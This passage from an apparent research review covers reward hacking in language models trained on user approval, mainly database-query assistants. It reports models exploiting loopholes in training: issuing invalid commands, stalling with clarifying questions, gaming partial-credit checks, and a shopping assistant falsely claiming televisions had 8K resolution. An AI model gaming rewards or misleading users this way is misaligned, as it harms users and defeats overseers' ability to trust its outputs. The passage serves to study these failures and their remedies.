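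Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the model found loopholes in the training. At first, the training ignored attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it asked clarifying questions to put off risky changes, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The company noticed both problems and changed the reward. It believes such loopholes are harder to exploit with real users who are trying to get something done than in a simulation.

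That is a fair point about code, which people run and which often breaks if it is wrong, but it is less convincing for database queries. If the owner saves the query behind the 550 and runs it every Monday, its survival would count as a sign of quality. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves.

Companies can also have experts rate the answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, experienced programmers still approved almost half of the trained model's wrong programs, but they had only ten minutes each. An analyst with more time, access to the data and knowledge of the refund rule would presumably catch more. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters have another advantage, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer and so can't tailor it to that person's weaknesses.

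Finally, developers can train on answers that software can check, for example by comparing a query's result with that of a gold query. The model then gains nothing from looking right to a user, but it can still exploit gaps in the check. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) describes a reward that gave partial credit for partly correct results. Asked for the city where an athlete had won the most medals, the model CodeGemma returned all of the athlete's medals, with their cities and tournaments. It reused the same query for other athletes, changing only the name. A user would spot this at once, but some flaws are less obvious. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) finds that several published rewards can be exploited because they compare results on only one database, and proposes grading queries on databases that the model never sees.

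### Evidence from text-to-SQL itself

No published study seems to have trained a text-to-SQL model on approval from people who can't check its answers and then measured whether those people approve more of its mistakes after the training.

Iyer and colleagues retrained their assistant on real users' approvals, but they checked only in the last of three rounds how many wrong queries users had approved, so their figure of 6.3% can't be compared with earlier rounds. An expert also rewrote the queries that users rejected, which would have hidden much of any harm from training on approval. Cook and colleagues replaced the human with a model that had access to the gold query, so it was unlikely to approve a believable mistake. The work on exploitable SQL rewards concerns automatic checks and involves no users.

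Existing products may also be less exposed to the strong form than a chatbot like ChatGPT, because most of the documented ones are not described as retraining a model on ratings. Making a model's errors more convincing in general would probably take repeated selection over many answers.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

If users can't judge an answer when they receive it, a company can ask them again once they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. They trained one version of Llama 3 on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater learned whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A language model generated both the ratings and the outcomes, because letting real people make bad purchases for training would be costly and ethically awkward.

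They then recruited 200 people to use one of the two assistants. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the assistant. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, rated the assistant again and chose whether to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
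|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

(A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product.)

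A company might not notice the problem, because people at first liked both assistants equally well (first row), even though one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one published example, a model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

A database assistant could use the same method by asking the owner to rate January's sales figure after the accountant has closed the month. The owner would then know that the 600 should have been 400, and the rating would reflect the refund. This works only for figures that someone later compares with a reliable source. Unlike buyers, who soon find out what kind of television they have, the owner may never learn how many customers an inner join left out.

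*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes a broader version of this, in which a model predicts several kinds of user behavior over different periods instead of a single reaction. If one signal improves while the others get worse, developers can see that the model being trained may be gaming it. *CharacterFlywheel* is more cautious and uses predicted ratings only to help rank candidate answers, without training the model directly to maximize them.

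Removing bad examples before training has had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. The assistant stopped inventing bookings but began steering users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to recognize as harmful. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up to three quarters of the training data. A company that uses a verifier to filter approved queries could have the same problem, since training would preserve the errors that both the user and the verifier miss.

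Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on the model trained with the two simplest tests.

Giving raters better tools addresses the cause more directly. Wen and colleagues mention tools such as splitting a task into parts, having a model criticize the answer, and generating test cases. They cite a 2023 case study by Zhong, Snell and others in which people who couldn't program labeled SQL queries indirectly, through examples. But they point out that researchers have rarely tested such tools on errors subtle enough to mislead people. The trials of step-by-step explanations suggest that people who don't know SQL can catch more mistakes with the right interface, though none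 of these trials involved training a model on the improved ratings.
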